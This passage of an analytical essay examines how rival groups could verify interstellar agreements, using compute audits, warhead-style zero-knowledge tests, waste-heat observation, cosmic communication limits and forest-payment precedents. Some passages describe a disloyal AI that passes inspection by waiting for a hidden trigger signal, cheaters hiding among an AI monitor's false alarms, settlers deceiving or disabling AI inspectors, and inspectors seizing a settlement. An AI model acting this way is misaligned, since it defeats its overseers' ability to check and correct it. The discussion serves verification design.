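Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because AI chips round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The draft proposes that the prover record everything that affects the order, including the chip model, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. One critic accepted that this could work for running finished models but expected it to be much harder for training. The critic also warned that a burdensome system would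 push both honest and dishonest work onto unmonitored machines. Another reader worried that the AI systems looking for forbidden uses would raise so many false alarms that the verifier would learn to ignore them, allowing a cheater to hide among them.

The last step, which the draft only sketches, is to account for leftover capacity. The verifier would simulate how busy the machines should have been and compare this with what they produced. It could also fill all of a machine's memory with random numbers and ask for some of them back without warning. A machine answers from its own working memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the numbers from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a slow answer suggests that something else is occupying the space. Filling the working memory of a whole unit would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. The draft reports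 no known demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing alone.

Checking for leftover capacity matters more for enforcing the ban than tapping the cables does. A state that secretly uses an AI system usually wants the results, which have to leave through a cable, but a suffering mind can run for a thousand years without sending anything to anyone. If the nature group loaded one before the verifier fitted the taps, no traffic would ever reveal it.

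Random checks can also miss small breaches. In one of the draft's examples, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, and another 100 chips produce zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample. If no proof fails in a day, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, but that could still be more than four million requests.

The design does not deal with hidden data centres. When a reader pointed out that it needs a trusted way to track chips, the author agreed and called this an important problem to solve first. The trading groups would have an advantage if they started early. When they first divide the stars, neither share contains any factories, so each group could watch the other build its first ones and count what they produced. A group that began a thousand years later would have to search for everything already built.

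### Comparing sealed objects without opening them

The nature group might declare a million identical computers running happy minds when some of the machines are empty boxes. The welfare group would want to confirm that the machines are all the same, while the nature group might want to keep the design secret. Nuclear inspectors face this problem with warheads. They must confirm that a warhead is real before a state gets credit for dismantling it, without learning how to build one.

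In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed comparing each warhead with one known to be real, without recording an image of either. They published a simpler version in *Nature* in 2014. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that version with two cups. Alice says both cups contain the same number of marbles, but she will not say how many. She prepares two buckets and says each holds 100 marbles minus that number. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket and then counts 100 marbles in each.

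Suppose Alice is lying, and the cups hold 30 and 40 marbles. She could put 70 in one bucket and 60 in the other, and hope that Bob pairs each bucket with the cup that brings the total to 100. If he pairs them the other way, he counts 90 and 110. He has an even chance of catching her each round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

In the warhead version, neutrons are the marbles. A beam of neutrons is aimed at the object, and those that pass through reach a set of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel full of droplets, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in place. Before the inspection, the host secretly gives each detector as many bubbles as a real warhead would prevent. If the beam would make 1,200 bubbles at one spot with nothing in the way, but only 500 through a real warhead, the host starts that detector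 with 700. A real warhead then brings every detector to about 1,200, and the inspector sees a blank image. A fake that let through enough neutrons to make 650 bubbles would bring this detector to 1,350, which exceeds the expected count by more than four times the usual random variation.

The blank image reveals nothing about the design, because the inspector could have produced it with no warhead in the beam. The host cannot safely prepare detectors to suit a fake, because the inspector chooses at random which set to use on which object. The detectors also have no electronics for either side to tamper with.

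Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, worked out the odds for a host that presents *n* objects, including one genuine reference. The host's best strategy is to make all the others fake and prepare matching detectors for them. It escapes if the inspector happens to use the one honest set on the reference, which has a 1/*n* chance. If the inspector also overlooks a mismatch with probability *β*, the host's chance of escaping is at most

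1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*).

With ten objects and a 10% chance of overlooking a mismatch, this is 19%, and repeating the test lowers it further.

Philippe and colleagues then tested the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood, with seven detectors in a row. They measured one arrangement that matched the reference and four that did not, and added up ten exposures of each. The matching arrangement gave a flat result, varying no more than chance would produce. The method clearly detected three of the others, which had the pattern swapped from left to right, a steel cube added, or a steel cube removed. The fourth had a single steel cube replaced with an aluminium one. A genuine object would look at least that different 1.3% of the time, so they recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes this small.

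The experiment used one beam energy and one viewing angle, and it involved no nuclear material. The 2014 version in *Nature* relied only on simulations, as does *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), which uses slower neutrons to compare the part of a warhead that contains the nuclear fuel.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories describe a more basic limit in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. The test shows only that objects are alike, so they could all match "an empty container". The inspector needs at least one warhead that is certainly real, perhaps chosen from a missile on active duty, and must then guard it between inspections. Marleau and colleagues also warn that an honest mistake can reveal secrets. If the neutron source failed to switch on, for example, the detectors would show the hidden starting pattern. A slight misalignment could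 leak the design gradually over many inspections.

The welfare group could get its reference by having an AI inspector examine one happy-mind computer thoroughly. Comparing the other machines with it would expose empty boxes and imitations. But neutrons cannot show which program a computer is running, so one machine could run a happy mind while an identical one runs a suffering mind. The method would help confirm entries for the quota and could show that the sealed computers used by AI inspectors are all built alike, but it cannot find a machine that the nature group never declared.

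### What waste heat can show from outside

Almost all the energy that a civilisation uses ends up as heat, and even hidden machines must radiate it away or eventually overheat. If the nature group surrounded a star like the Sun with collectors at the Earth's distance and used all its light, the collectors' outer surface would settle at about 120°C. The star would no longer be visible, but the collectors would emit the same power as infrared radiation.

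In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for alien civilisations in this way. Astronomers later used NASA's WISE infrared telescope to survey about 100,000 galaxies, and reported in 2015 that none was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Fifty gave off enough heat that the figure could be above 50%, but dust warmed by young stars can have the same effect. Project Hephaistos searched about five million stars in our own galaxy and in 2024 reported seven with unexplained infrared radiation. Radio observations soon suggested that the radiation from at least three of these came from distant background galaxies.

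The trading groups would have a much easier task than these astronomers because they would know which stars to watch, could record how each one looked before the deal, and could place telescopes nearby. Telescopes on several sides of a star would make it harder for a group to send its heat where nobody was looking. The images would still be out of date by however long the light took to arrive.

For the quota, heat sets an upper limit on total energy use, which the accounts alone cannot do. If the nature group says that it uses the output of 50 stars and leaves the other 950 wild, 50 should be bright in the infrared and 950 should look as they always did. An unlisted system that used a whole star's output would stand out. Energy the group has stored would not be visible this way, so the limit covers only what the group has used, not everything it owns. The heat also would not show how much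 of that energy went to happy minds, since a factory that uses the same power gives off just as much.

Heat is more useful for the site promise, because the nature group does not need to know why somebody is using a star that should be untouched. Large projects would be easy to see. Taking apart a planet like the Earth over a thousand years requires an average of about 8 × 10²¹ watts just to overcome gravity. If the machinery's waste heat equaled only 1% of that power and escaped from the planet's surface, the planet would give off more than 600 times as much heat as the Earth does and glow red. A small mine or a single parked ship would be much harder to see, so the groups would still need cameras or visits to enforce a ban on all machinery.

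This method helps least with verifying the ban. A million suffering minds that each used 20 watts would give off 20 megawatts of heat, about as much as a dark rock 140 metres across that absorbs sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun. A planetary system can contain a vast number of such rocks, and even measuring the heat of every one would not show whether a warm object contained happy or suffering minds.

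## Checking across interstellar and intergalactic distances

From 1,000 light years away, the welfare group would see the nature group's systems as they were 1,000 years ago. If somebody there started running a suffering mind today, no sign of it could reach the welfare group for 1,000 years, and an order to stop would take another 1,000 years to arrive.

The delay in checking depends on how far apart the shares are. Near the Sun, a sphere about 40 light years in radius holds roughly 1,000 star systems, so two compact neighbouring shares could exchange news within a century. But the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, and shares in different galaxies could be billions of light years apart.

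### Cheating until the news arrives

Checking on a partner and ending the deal after a breach works less well at a distance, because a cheat keeps the benefits of the deal until the news arrives. Suppose the nature group values the untouched systems at *b* a year, and keeping its own promises costs it *c* a year. If it cheats, it gets *b* without paying *c* for the *d* years that the news takes to travel, and then the welfare group starts using the 300 systems. Suppose also that each year there is a small chance *r* that the deal will end for an unrelated reason. The nature group then does at least as well by complying if

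*d* ≤ ln(*b*/*c*)/*r*.

If the deal is worth twice what a party gives up for it, and *r* is 0.1%, the longest workable delay is 693 years. The deal could hold between groups 500 light years apart but not 1,000. If *r* is 0.01%, the limit rises to about 6,900 years.

Only the one-way delay matters for retaliation, because the welfare group retaliates in its own share. The nature group starts losing wild places at once, though it will not know for another 1,000 years. Stopping a breach takes the full 2,000 years, so the victims of a broken ban may by then have suffered for longer than most human civilisations have lasted.

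Distance also rules out surprise inspections from home. A ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light takes 1,010 years to cover 1,000 light years, so the settlers could see it leave ten years before it arrived. A cryptographic proof with 40 rounds of questions and answers would take 80,000 years, so the nature group would have to send a finished proof that needs no replies. An honest group that appealed against a false accusation would wait 2,000 years for an answer. Inspectors, random draws and appeals would therefore have to be local.

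### The limit on reports from other galaxies

If two parties are far enough apart, news of a breach by one will never reach the other, because the expansion of space is speeding up and light can no longer cross the distance between them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving the Earth now can reach only galaxies within about 16.5 billion light years, a region that contains about 20 billion galaxies. This is a comoving distance, which measures how far apart galaxies are today and ignores any later stretching of the space between them. The same limit applies to light travelling towards Earth. We still see galaxies beyond it by light they emitted billions of years ago, but we will never see them as they are today (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025).

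Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, counts both a ship's outward trip and its message home against this maximum distance. If the ship leaves now at nearly the speed of light, the message uses up as much of the distance as the trip did. The settlers can report home only if they stop within half the maximum, or about 8.2 billion light years. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the region within that limit is one eighth of the reachable volume.

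For settlers who travel at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the greatest distance that allows *n* messages back and forth is

*R* = *vR*ₘₐₓ/(1 + *vn*),

where *R*ₘₐₓ is the whole budget, which Olson puts at 16.6 billion light years. The table applies this formula to several speeds.

| Speed of settlers, as a share of light speed | Farthest possible settlement, in billions of light years | Share of settled volume that can report home | Share that can also receive a reply |
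|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 100% | 16.6 | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 8.3 | 30% | 12.5% |
| 26% | 4.3 | 50% | 28% |
| 10% | 1.7 | 75% | 58% |

Slower settlers stay in contact with a larger share of what they settle, but they settle far less. Settlers travelling at nearly light speed have about 166 times as many galaxies within reporting range as those travelling at 10% of light speed. Relay stations would not extend the range, because a relayed message cannot arrive sooner than a direct one.

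A settlement exactly at the limit could report only that it had arrived. Closer settlements stay visible for longer, but not forever. Ord's equations imply that if something happens in a galaxy 1 billion light years away more than about 48 billion years from now, people here will never see it. For the Virgo Cluster, 50 million light years away, the cutoff is about 100 billion years from now. However long people here waited, they would see events just before the cutoff in ever slower motion, as the light grew fainter and stretched to longer wavelengths.

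These periods are short compared with how long a settlement might last. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years. If a settlement 1 billion light years away lived on their energy for 10 trillion years, observers at home could see less than half a percent of its history. Ord expects most lives and computation to come after galaxy groups have lost contact with one another. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilisation that waited 500 billion years for the universe to cool might in theory do a trillion times as much computing with the same energy. Other researchers have questioned this strategy. If it works, a nature group that had created no happy minds by the time contact ended might have broken its promise, or it might be waiting so that it can create far more of them.

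The limit also means that one message will be the last, which weakens any deal that relies on the threat of ending it. A partner that knows which exchange is the last has no reason to comply afterwards. If both sides expect that, the threat has no force at the exchange before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange. Olson estimates that the Milky Way could exchange at most about 2,770 messages with NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside our own group, and about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster. Partners who are unsure of each other's motives may still cooperate for a long time when thousands of exchanges remain, but there is much less room for this with only 70.

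Our home galaxy group, the Local Group, is the exception. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its 54 other galaxies together, so they will remain visible to one another while the rest of the universe moves away. Two parties that divided the Local Group could exchange messages indefinitely, although a question sent from the Milky Way to Andromeda and the reply would take about 5 million years in total.

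All these limits assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord notes that if it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there might be no limit on how far light could travel. Distant partners could then keep checking on each other, with ever longer delays.

Some groups would want promises about places beyond the reporting limit. Olson points out that a civilisation that cared only about its home galaxy would gain nothing from settling such places, because neither resources nor knowledge could ever come back. People might still care about what happens there, as they care about descendants they will never meet. The welfare group would be one example if it traded for happy minds to exist 10 billion light years away.

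### Inspecting settlers before they leave

If nobody at home can watch a settlement, the welfare group can still inspect the settlers before launch. It would verify what they intend and are able to do, because they would not yet have done anything.

The settlers might fit into a very small spacecraft. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes craft that each carry an advanced AI system and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base on arrival. Sending such craft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond it, would probably take no more energy than the Sun puts out in minutes or hours. The welfare group could study one design in great detail and then check that every craft matched it.

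The inspectors would test the settlers' goals much as they would test an AI inspector's. They would look for a stable intention to meet the quota by spending at least 10% of the settlement's energy on happy minds, and to obey the ban by refusing to create suffering ones. The nature group would check that none of the welfare group's craft was heading for a listed system, and that the settlers would not let their descendants move on to one.

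The nature group might try to change the settlers' orders after the inspection. MacAskill's craft would build a radio telescope array to receive further instructions, and one of these could tell the settlers to forget the promises. The groups could design the settlers to accept only orders that both had signed, but the signature scheme would have to resist attack for billions of years. A craft that could not receive orders would be safer from tampering, but the groups could not correct an honest mistake they discovered later, such as having left out a kind of animal that can suffer.

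A disloyal AI could also pass every test by waiting for a signal that the testers cannot produce. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to recognise. The nature group could make such a number by multiplying two primes, then send the primes after the launch. An expedition travelling alone would have no outside supervisor to step in when the signal came, so the inspectors would have to find the plan before the expedition left.

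They would also have to inspect every craft, since a secret launch could found a settlement whose settlers had promised nothing. Inspection would be easier if all the craft left from a few places. Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) considers intergalactic settlement in which each site launches far more craft than usual. If settlers instead spread in short hops, each settlement would build the next craft, and the welfare group would have inspected only the first generation.

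Whatever the inspection finds, the welfare group has to keep its side of the deal without learning whether the settlers keep theirs. If it spares 300 systems at home in return for happy minds beyond the reporting limit, it will never find out whether it should stop. It should therefore agree only if the expected benefit is large enough. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the settlers will keep the quota, and that otherwise they will create no happy minds at all, a promise of 100 systems' worth has an expected value of only 80 systems' worth.

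### Would distant settlements keep their promises?

Inspection before launch is useful only if the settlers keep the same goals for as long as the deal is meant to last. Forethought argues that they could, partly because computers can correct errors in stored data. A settlement could keep several copies of its founding goals and repair any copy that differed from the majority. Suppose there are nine copies, and each piece of data in each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of damage between checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that a given piece is damaged in at least five copies is about one in 8 trillion.

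Even if data were stored perfectly, settlers would still have to learn, and learning could change their values. Forethought proposes waking copies of the original mind for important decisions, briefing them in different ways and checking whether they agree. An institution might send hard cases to a central interpreter while its members can communicate, but a settlement that had lost contact would need its own copy. Forethought concludes that, with such precautions, colonies could keep the same values after losing contact with one another. It thinks it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, though it cannot rule out every source of drift.

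Even very rare drift would matter for the ban. If the settlers of one galaxy in a million abandoned their promises, the total resources used for happy minds would hardly change, but 20,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies could contain unlimited suffering.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes conditions in which disloyalty would be common. Colonists' values vary or change, colonies act independently, and nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled systems, which go to whoever arrives first. The colonists who spread fastest then dominate the frontier, whatever the first settlers wanted.

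In Hanson's model, each colony launches *N* "seeds", or new colony ships, and one in *A* survives the journey on average, so each colony has an average of *N*/*A* successors. If this number is greater than 1 at the frontier, some colonists can launch sooner with fewer seeds and still multiply. They pull ahead and become the new frontier. The competition continues until each frontier colony has just one surviving successor on average, even though it uses its resources to spread as fast as it can.

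Colonies at that frontier would dwindle if they kept a promise that reduced the number of seeds they launched. If honouring the quota meant launching 10% fewer, each generation of loyal frontier colonies would be 10% smaller than the last. About 35% would remain after 10 generations, and about one in 38,000 after 100.

Punishing disloyal colonies might not be possible. In an email discussion in March 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai agreed that any enforcers would have to be colonists in the same area. Hanson expected the resources needed to catch colonists who had slipped ahead to grow roughly exponentially with their lead. By the time anyone detected a violation and arrived in force, the violators' new seeds would already have been flying for years. Dai suggested that colonists could attack the descendants of violators wherever they met them. Hanson replied that colonists would then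 have to treat every probe that could not prove its ancestry as an enemy, and that violators who stayed ahead might not care.

Critics of this model dispute how much selection there would be. Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) notes that Hanson's short hops produce many generations, whereas long-range settlement produces few. In the example above, 73% of loyal colonies would remain after three generations. How much the settlers' values would vary is also uncertain, and Hanson himself wrote in April 1998 that it was not clear how much mutation such colonists would undergo.

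Loyal settlers could also race to the frontier first and keep to the quota afterwards. Instructions to do this would weigh almost nothing. If they slowed a craft by one part in a billion, it would be only 16 light years behind its rivals after travelling 16 billion light years, and there is little reachable space beyond that. But during the race these settlers would look just like settlers who had abandoned the quota, and observers at home might lose contact before they could tell which they were. This strategy does not help with the ban, which also applies during the race.

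Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Jointly inspecting every craft before launch would be such coordination, and it would remove much of the variety that the 1998 model assumes. Inspections would have to begin before anyone left, because a fast craft that escaped inspection might be impossible to catch. Forethought's case is therefore strongest if craft launch directly from a few inspected sites, and Hanson's is strongest if settlement proceeds in many short hops, with colonies designing their own successors.

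### Inspectors that travel with the settlers

The welfare group could also send its own AI inspectors on the nature group's craft. They would add little weight, and they could keep checking long after the craft lost contact with home. In an unsettled galaxy, they would arrive before anyone had built anything, so they could count the settlers' machines from the first one.

An inspector that found a suffering mind 10 billion light years away could never tell anyone at home, so the finding could not affect the 300 spared systems. It would be useful only if someone near the inspector could act on it.

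The groups could give the inspector a narrow power, such as the ability to cut the electricity to a computer it had found in breach. They would have to build this power into the settlement's machines from the start. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so a police force that arrived later might never get in. An inspector with wider powers could deter more breaches, but it could also take over the settlement.

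A local deposit would avoid some of that danger. On arrival, the settlers could put the inspectors in charge of some of the new systems. The inspectors would leave those systems wild as long as the settlers kept their promises, and fill them with happy minds if they did not. Settlers who broke their promises would then lose something they cared about within their own galaxy, whether or not anyone at home knew.

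The two groups could go further and send settlers to every galaxy together, each with its own share. In a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, a breach would then be at most about 100,000 light years from the victims' allies. Gravity holds a galaxy together, so there would be no point after which messages could no longer arrive. This would replace one deal across billions of light years with many local ones. It seems the most promising arrangement for places beyond the reporting limit, because home would not have to respond to anything. However, the groups would lose some freedom to choose where their shares were, and the local delay could still be too long for the threat of ending the deal to work.

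The nature group's settlers might try to disable or deceive the inspectors, knowing that no help would come. The inspectors could make this harder by keeping copies in many systems and comparing what they saw. They could also require regular messages from one another, so that the loss of one copy would count as a warning. The inspectors would also need some factories, power supplies and communication links of their own, because these safeguards would fail if the settlers controlled them all.

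The two sides might also come to disagree in good faith about what counts as suffering. Forethought suggests that separated civilisations could carry identical procedures for settling their differences if they met again. Settlers and inspectors could likewise take a copy of the agreed arbiter and a record of its past decisions.

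## Whether the deal changed what the partner would have done

Even if every inspection and proof works perfectly and shows that the nature group has never run a suffering mind, the ban may have gained the welfare group nothing. The nature group wants wild places and may never have had any use for suffering minds. The welfare group would then have made concessions in return for something it was going to get anyway, although neither side had broken a promise.

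Let *B* be what the ban is worth to the welfare group if the nature group would otherwise have run suffering minds, measured in systems' worth of happy minds. Let *q* be the chance that the nature group would have run none even without the deal. The ban is then worth (1 − *q*)*B* on average. Since the welfare group gives up 300 systems' worth of happy minds for the quota's 100, it gains only if

(1 − *q*)*B* > 200.

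*B* has to be more than 400 if *q* is 50%, and more than 4,000 if *q* is 95%. The same question applies to the quota. If the nature group would have spent 4% of its energy on happy minds anyway, the deal adds only 60 systems' worth, and the 200 in the formula becomes 240.

The nature group has a similar worry about the 300 listed systems. If the welfare group listed its dimmest and most remote stars, it might not have reached them for 10,000 years. During that time, the nature group would be keeping its side of the deal in return for wilderness that nobody was going to touch.

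How much a party gives up by keeping a promise is some evidence of what it would otherwise have done. The welfare group wants to fill every system with happy lives, so sparing 300 systems must eventually interfere with its plans. The nature group has little reason of its own to spend a tenth of its energy on happy minds. But a group with no interest in suffering minds gives up nothing by promising not to run any. The ban restricts it only where suffering comes with something it wants, such as predators on a planet it has seeded with animals. The welfare group can therefore be fairly sure that a ban covering animals such as gazelles changes what happens, while a ban covering only digital minds may change nothing.

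### Why contracts do not help

This is the problem of counterfactual trust, and Ord thinks contract law cannot solve it. Contracts penalise breaches, and a partner that does what it promised has not committed one, even if it would have done the same without the deal. A deposit does not help either, because a nature group that keeps the ban is entitled to its deposit back, whatever its reasons.

The welfare group could ask the nature group to declare, with a penalty for lying, that it would have run suffering minds without the deal. An AI inspector might then search the group's old planning records. This would turn part of the problem into a factual question about what the group was planning when it signed. But plans change, and even the group may not know what it would have done later.

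Ord points out that long deals make the problem worse for this reason. Suppose that without the deal, the nature group would have had a 1% chance each century of coming to reject suffering minds for good. The chance that the ban still makes a difference after *n* centuries is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 10,000 years. Averaged over those 10,000 years, the welfare group gets 63% of the benefit it traded for, and over 100,000 years it gets 10%. The nature group's values could also have changed for the worse, which would make the ban more valuable than it first seemed. Either way, the original estimate becomes less useful over time.

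The deal may also change the partner. Ord cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons. A nature group that has kept the ban on running suffering minds for 10,000 years may have come to believe in it. If so, it would keep the ban even if the payments stopped, so the welfare group would have no reason to renew them. The earlier payments could still have been well spent, because without the deal the nature group might have run suffering minds all along.

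### Being paid to drop a bad plan

If a partner knows that the other side will pay it to change its plans, it has a reason to adopt worse plans. The blogger jefftk (2014), in *Counterfactual Trust*, compares this to a neighbour who considers adding a second storey that would block someone's view of the sea. If the view is worth more than the extra storey, both are better off when the owner of the view pays the neighbour not to build. But the neighbour may have proposed the storey only to get the money. jefftk suggests that in a well-developed market for promises to be vegetarian, people might eat meat only so they could sell the promise to stop.

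In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc also finds that people making a moral trade have an incentive to misrepresent their beliefs. He surveyed about 4,300 Americans on deals such as a Democrat and a Republican both giving to a neutral charity instead of to their parties. Large majorities were open to such trades, but credibility was their main practical concern. The concern is reasonable, because someone who never meant to give to their party can gain by claiming they had planned to.

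The nature group could announce a research programme that needs millions of suffering minds, then offer to cancel it in exchange for resources. If only one in five groups with such a programme really meant to go ahead, and the welfare group could not tell which, it would give up on average five times the requested resources for each real change. Accepting these offers would also encourage other groups to announce similar programmes. Groups that mainly want to prevent bad outcomes are especially exposed to this. Forethought warns that they bear the risk of threats against their values but benefit less from coordination than others do.

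A group could go further and actually change its values. Forethought describes how this might happen when many groups want something to exist but would each rather the others provided it. Someone might design a contract that takes effect only if every group that cares about the thing agrees to contribute. A group that expected this could modify itself so that it no longer cared. It would then be certain to refuse, so the designer would leave it out, and the others would provide what it had originally wanted. Every group has the same incentive, and if they all modify themselves, nobody contributes.

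Forethought considers a reply in which the designer commits in advance to include everyone who ever cared. A group that modified itself would then refuse the offer and the deal would fail, which its earlier self would not have wanted. But the designer would have to verify the history of each group's values and commit before the groups changed themselves, which could lead to a race. Forethought suspects there may be no solution, and for this reason currently favours taxation over voluntary contracts.

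The same trick would work between two groups. A nature group that mildly liked happy minds might have spent 4% of its energy on them without a deal. If it removed that preference before the talks, it could ask the welfare group for something in return for the full 10%. It would not have to lie, and an AI inspector that examined its present goals would correctly report that it did not care about happy minds. The inspector would need a record of the group's earlier values to detect the change.

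### Norway's forest agreements

The closest large-scale real example is paying states to keep their forests. The state controls the forest, a foreign buyer wants it left standing, and satellites can show whether it is still there. Pelc treats Norway's payments to Brazil as a moral trade. Both countries may value the rainforest, but Brazil gives up more economic development by leaving it alone.

Norway made agreements with three countries between 2008 and 2010. In each, it offered about $5 for every tonne of carbon dioxide that the country kept out of the air, compared with a baseline.

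| Agreement | Norway's offer | Reference level | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2008 | Up to $1 billion by 2015 | Average clearing in the Amazon from 1996 to 2005, about 19,500 km² a year | About $1.2 billion by 2019, then a freeze until 2023 |
| Guyana, 2009 | Up to $250 million by 2015 | Loss of 0.275% of the forest a year | Most of the money, with deductions when clearing rose |
| Indonesia, 2010 | Up to $1 billion | Average emissions over the ten years to 2016 | Nothing for reduced emissions until $56 million in 2022 |

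Factual trust was not much of a problem in Brazil, because the country's space agency, INPE, maps clearing in the Amazon from satellite images every year and publishes the results. Brazil therefore did not have to admit foreign inspectors. Clearing fell from nearly 28,000 km² in 2004 to about 4,600 km² in 2012, which looks like a great success for the agreement.

Most of the fall in deforestation came before Norway offered anything. Brazil had strengthened enforcement in 2004 for its own reasons, and by 2007 clearing was down to about 11,700 km², already 40% below the reference level. Under the rules, each cleared hectare counted as 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide released. If clearing had stayed at its 2007 level, Brazil could have claimed savings worth about $1.4 billion a year. Norway's whole offer was smaller than that, so it never paid for all the calculated savings, but the formula could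 not show which savings the offer had caused.

In 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that ran the fund receiving the money, and Norway stopped paying. Clearing reached about 13,000 km² in 2021. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the fund in January 2023, Norway resumed payments, and by 2025 clearing was below 6,000 km² a year. Each change in payments came with a change in Brazil's own policy, so the figures do not show how much the money mattered.

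Guyana had the opposite problem, because it had cleared so little forest that a baseline drawn from its own past would have left almost nothing to pay for. The two countries instead set the reference level at the midpoint between Guyana's historical rate of 0.03% a year and a developing-country average of 0.52%. Guyana's clearing then rose to 0.079% in 2012, more than double its old rate, but the country still earned money because this was well below the reference level. To discourage such increases, the agreement reduced the payment once clearing passed 0.056%, and would have cut it to nothing at 0.1%.

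Guyana might have cleared even more forest without the programme, because high gold prices were encouraging mining, so the payments did not necessarily reward it for doing worse. Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019, *PNAS*) estimated what would have happened without the programme from a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier forest loss had followed a similar path. They found that the programme reduced tree-cover loss by 35% from 2010 to 2015, and that losses rose after the payments ended. The same forest record can therefore be counted as a large saving, a moderate saving or an increase in clearing, depending on the baseline.

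Norway accepted that Indonesia had cut its emissions by about 11 million tonnes in 2016–17, based on satellite data that independent reviewers had checked, but the money did not arrive. Indonesia ended its agreement with Norway in September 2021, citing the lack of payment. The two governments signed a new agreement a year later, and Norway then paid the $56 million.

### Carbon credits and control areas

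Smaller forest projects sell carbon credits, each meant to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide that would have been emitted without the project. For years, developers had considerable freedom to choose the baseline. West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, tested the results at 26 project sites in six countries in Africa, Asia and South America.

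For each project, they built a "synthetic control", the method Roopsind and colleagues used for Guyana. They took similar places without a project and weighted them so that their combined deforestation matched the project area's in the years before the project began. Deforestation in this weighted group after the start date served as an estimate of what would have happened without the project. If a developer predicted that the project area would lose 2,000 hectares, but it lost 600 and the control lost 700, the developer would claim to have saved 1,400 hectares when the project had really saved 100.

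West and colleagues found that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Eighteen provided enough information for a comparison with their claims. These were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers estimated that only 5.4 million, about 6%, would represent real reductions.

In a rebuttal, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard and colleagues (2023) argued that West and colleagues had used unsuitable deforestation data, which led to poorly matched and unstable control areas. They also reported calculation errors and objected that the sample was too small to justify condemning more than 100 other projects. Some of this criticism applies to the method in general. Two forests can look alike on a satellite map even though a new road is about to reach only one of them, and developers may know this when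 they choose where to work.

Other studies have found better results for the projects. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) compared 40 projects with matched patches of forest elsewhere and found 47% less deforestation in the project areas over the first five years. This does not necessarily contradict the finding about credits. If control areas lose 1,000 hectares and a project loses 530, the project has nearly halved deforestation, but if its baseline was 3,000 hectares, it will still sell about five times as many credits as that reduction justifies. Probst and colleagues (2024) combined earlier evaluations of many types of carbon project and estimated that about a quarter of the credits from avoided deforestation represented real reductions.

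The exact share remains uncertain, but the error is in the direction one would expect when sellers help set their own baselines. SWP's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility and Its Role in International Forest Finance* concludes that forest projects overall have lost trust because of doubts about whether the savings were additional, meaning that they would not have happened anyway. Verra, the largest registry of such credits, has since begun allocating baselines from regional data instead of letting developers set them.

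### Paying for the forest that is still there

Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility in November 2025 to avoid this argument about baselines. Vista Analyse (2025) explains that the facility pays countries for the forest they have standing, whereas earlier schemes paid for reductions in emissions. Under the plan described in Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025), the fund would invest $25 billion from governments and charities and $100 billion from private investors. After paying its investors and sponsors, it would give up to 74 countries about $4 a year for each hectare of forest that satellites confirmed was still there.

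A country can join if its forest loss has averaged no more than 0.5% a year over three years. According to Plant-for-the-Planet's *Mapping the TFFF*, the scheme deducts $400 for each hectare cleared if the country's deforestation rate is below 0.3%, $800 if the rate is higher, and $140 for each hectare that fire degrades. Only 20 of the 74 countries would qualify immediately.

Suppose a country has 10 million hectares of forest and clears 20,000 of them a year, or 0.2%. It earns $40 million, loses $8 million in deductions, and receives $32 million. If it would have cleared the same area without the fund, the sponsors get nothing for their money. They are relying on the deductions to discourage future clearing, since each additional hectare would cost the country at least $400. Frederic Hache of the EU Green Finance Observatory told Carbon Brief that $4 a hectare was too little to compete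 with growing crops for export. The $400 deduction is a better measure of the incentive, though a farm on the cleared land could earn money every year.

The rules still include some baselines. Inesc (2025) reports that countries must show that the payments will not replace money they already spend on forests, so a government that expected to join could cut its forest budget first. A UN concept note says that a country can stay in only if its deforestation rate does not rise, which gives it a reason not to reduce the rate too far before joining. Both rules reward looking worse at the start, but much less than a scheme that pays for every tonne below the baseline.

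The economist Bård Harstad thinks the payments will do too little to change behaviour. In *How (not) to conserve tropical forests*, he argues that the real risk is that the fund will raise the money and still fail to protect forests. SIEPR's policy brief *Improving Tropical Forest Financing* proposes loans that a country must repay only if deforestation is high. It estimates that these would cost 20 to 32% as much as grants for the same amount of conservation.

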